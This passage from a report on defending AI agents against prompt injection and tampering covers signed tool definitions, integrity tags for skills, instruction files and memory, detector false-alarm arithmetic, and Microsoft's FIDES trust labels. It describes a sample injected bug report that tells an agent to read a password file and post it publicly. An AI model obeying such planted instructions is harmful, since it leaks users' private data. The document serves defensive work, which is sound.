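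Alternatively, the provider can sign the definition. In *ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension of the protocol, the signature covers the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions, and the client must verify it before showing the tool to the user or the model. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a scheme that requires a check when the client loads a tool and again when the agent calls it, and a new signature and fresh authorisation for any functional change. Under this scheme, a provider could not replace a tool silently, but the user would still have to judge whether the new version was safe.

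### Skills, instruction files and memory

The same methods could protect the other files that an agent trusts. A client could verify a skill package's signature when it installs the package and each time it loads it. It could compare an instruction file with an approved copy whenever the agent starts. It could also tag each memory entry when the agent writes it and check the tag when the agent reads it.

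There is much less evidence about these checks in use than about changes to tools. Lotfi and colleagues warn that skill files and editor rules files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project, can hide instructions and come from the same untrusted sources as tools. They call integrity across this supply chain an open problem and write that long-term memory has no robust way to verify that its contents remain authentic and unaltered. The incidents at McKinsey and xAI show why an operator might want such checks, but not how well any check works.

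### Harmless changes that break a marker

An exact marker breaks if the text changes for any reason. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, hashed the registry's description of each server over 89 days. In the last 30 days, an average of 38.7 descriptions a day stopped matching their previous hash. The registry had nearly 19,000 entries at the end of that period. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

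Several kinds of harmless change can set off an alarm:

- **Spacing.** Bharti's own scanner stores a hash with each safety verdict. A later check flagged 781 verdicts as out of date, but 34 of these were false alarms, because the scanner had trimmed spaces before hashing and the checking code had not. Running the same clean-up code on both sides prevents this.
- **Unicode clean-up.** A program may store an accented letter as one character instead of two. Normalising the text before hashing, as Cocktail does before computing its seeds, avoids this if the agent also reads the normalised text.
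- **Template edits.** A system prompt that includes the date has a different hash every day. Software can hash the fixed wording and check the date separately, but if a developer rewords the template, somebody has to approve a new hash.
- **Changes in the surroundings.** One tool in the *ProbeID* study lists the folders it may open. Its answer changed because of a change on the researchers' computer, and they excluded it from their count.
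- **Authorised updates.** A new version needs a new hash or signature, and the system has to record who approved it.

Re-tokenisation and compaction can also break a marker without any attack.

Asking the user to approve every change is risky, because a user who sees dozens of harmless updates may approve a malicious one without reading it. Bharti's scanner instead labels the old verdict as stale, and a periodic sweep screens descriptions again. In its records, 379 of the 747 verdicts that were really out of date had been wrong from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Hashing the current text would not have prevented this error, so the scanner now rejects any copy more than 24 hours old.

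### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 items a day, 10 of which have been altered. A detector that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff spend more than nine hours a day on them.

In general, let *r* be the share of items that are altered, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

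*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Here the share of alarms that are real is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Better detection cannot raise this share, because the detection rate *d* is already 1. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The table applies Gakh and Bahsi's rates for complete packages to the same 10,000 items. Most of the detection comes from scanners other than the canaries, and Rebuff's figures hold only if its developers had adopted the researchers' improvements.

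| Package | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 10 | 1,269 |
| Rebuff, improved | 98.1% | 3.4% | 9.8 | 340 |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% | 8.4 | 0 |

Vigil raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 1,000 harmless prompts. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a day. The test also contained 11 attacks for every harmless prompt, so even LLM Guard's false alarms made up only about 1% of all its alarms.

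Adding detectors can increase false alarms. When Munirathinam added one to an existing package, the false alarm rate on 339 harmless prompts rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. Tuning can help a great deal. When its developer tuned ctxsentry, a scanner for known injection patterns, findings on one repository of 3,300 files fell from 733 to five, with no detections lost on the tool's own benchmark. That benchmark can't show whether any of the 728 discarded findings were real.

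An exact tag almost never flags unchanged text, but harmless changes affect staff the same way false alarms do. If the 10,000 items changed as often as the descriptions in Bharti's registry, there would be about 20 harmless changes a day alongside the 10 malicious ones. If there were one malicious change a month, there would be about 600 harmless changes for each malicious one.

### The missing count of undetected alterations

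Nobody knows how many alterations to expect, because an alteration that passes the check raises no alarm. An operator who records 10 alterations a day may have caught all of them or one in a hundred. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, which suggests that obvious attacks are rare. But the scanner looked for known patterns, and Kraishan points out that it would have missed disguised instructions.

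An operator can estimate a check's miss rate by planting alterations. If the check catches all 300 planted alterations, its miss rate for alterations of that kind is probably below 1%. The estimate doesn't cover attacks that the operator didn't think to plant.

Laboratory tests of released packages cannot replace measurements in use. Gakh and Bahsi chose attacks that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, but the same attacks succeeded only about 2% of the time on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company with a newer model would face a different mix of successful attacks, and its ordinary mail would probably produce a different false-alarm rate.

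### FIDES and labels outside the text

Microsoft's FIDES, the main alternative to a marker inside the text, labels each piece of content instead of trying to detect attacks. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. Each piece of content gets two labels, which FIDES stores outside the text. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label says how private the content is. The wording of an email cannot change its label, and the model does not have to repeat or preserve anything.

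The labels take effect in three steps:

1. A tool labels what it returns. The developer of a mail-reading tool would label messages from outside as untrusted.
2. When the agent combines content, the software gives the result the most restrictive of the labels. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted.
3. Before a tool runs, code compares the labels on the context with the tool's policy. If the policy forbids the call, the software blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

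In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports, and one report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents in a public comment. The model may obey the first part, because the policy lets it read files. But the file is labelled private, so the software then blocks the comment. A tool that writes files would not run either, because the context contains an untrusted report.

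By default, FIDES also gives the main model only a reference to untrusted text. A second model with no tools reads the text and returns a summary, which FIDES also labels untrusted. This requires an extra model call, and the agent has to work from a summary instead of the original.

These rules can stop actions prompted by unmarked email, but they can also block legitimate work. Once an untrusted email enters the context, everything after it is untrusted unless the developer removes the email. If the email assistant's sending tool refused untrusted contexts, every reply to an outside supplier would need approval. An assistant that wrote 200 such replies a day would produce 200 approval requests, nearly all for legitimate messages, and a busy user might approve a malicious one out of habit.

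FIDES also depends on correct labels. If the developer forgets to label a tool's output, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, and Microsoft has asked users whether this default should be stricter. Even correct labels do not show whether trusted text has changed. If an intruder rewrote the system prompt in a trusted database, FIDES would label the new version trusted too, and only a hash or tag on the approved text would reveal the change.
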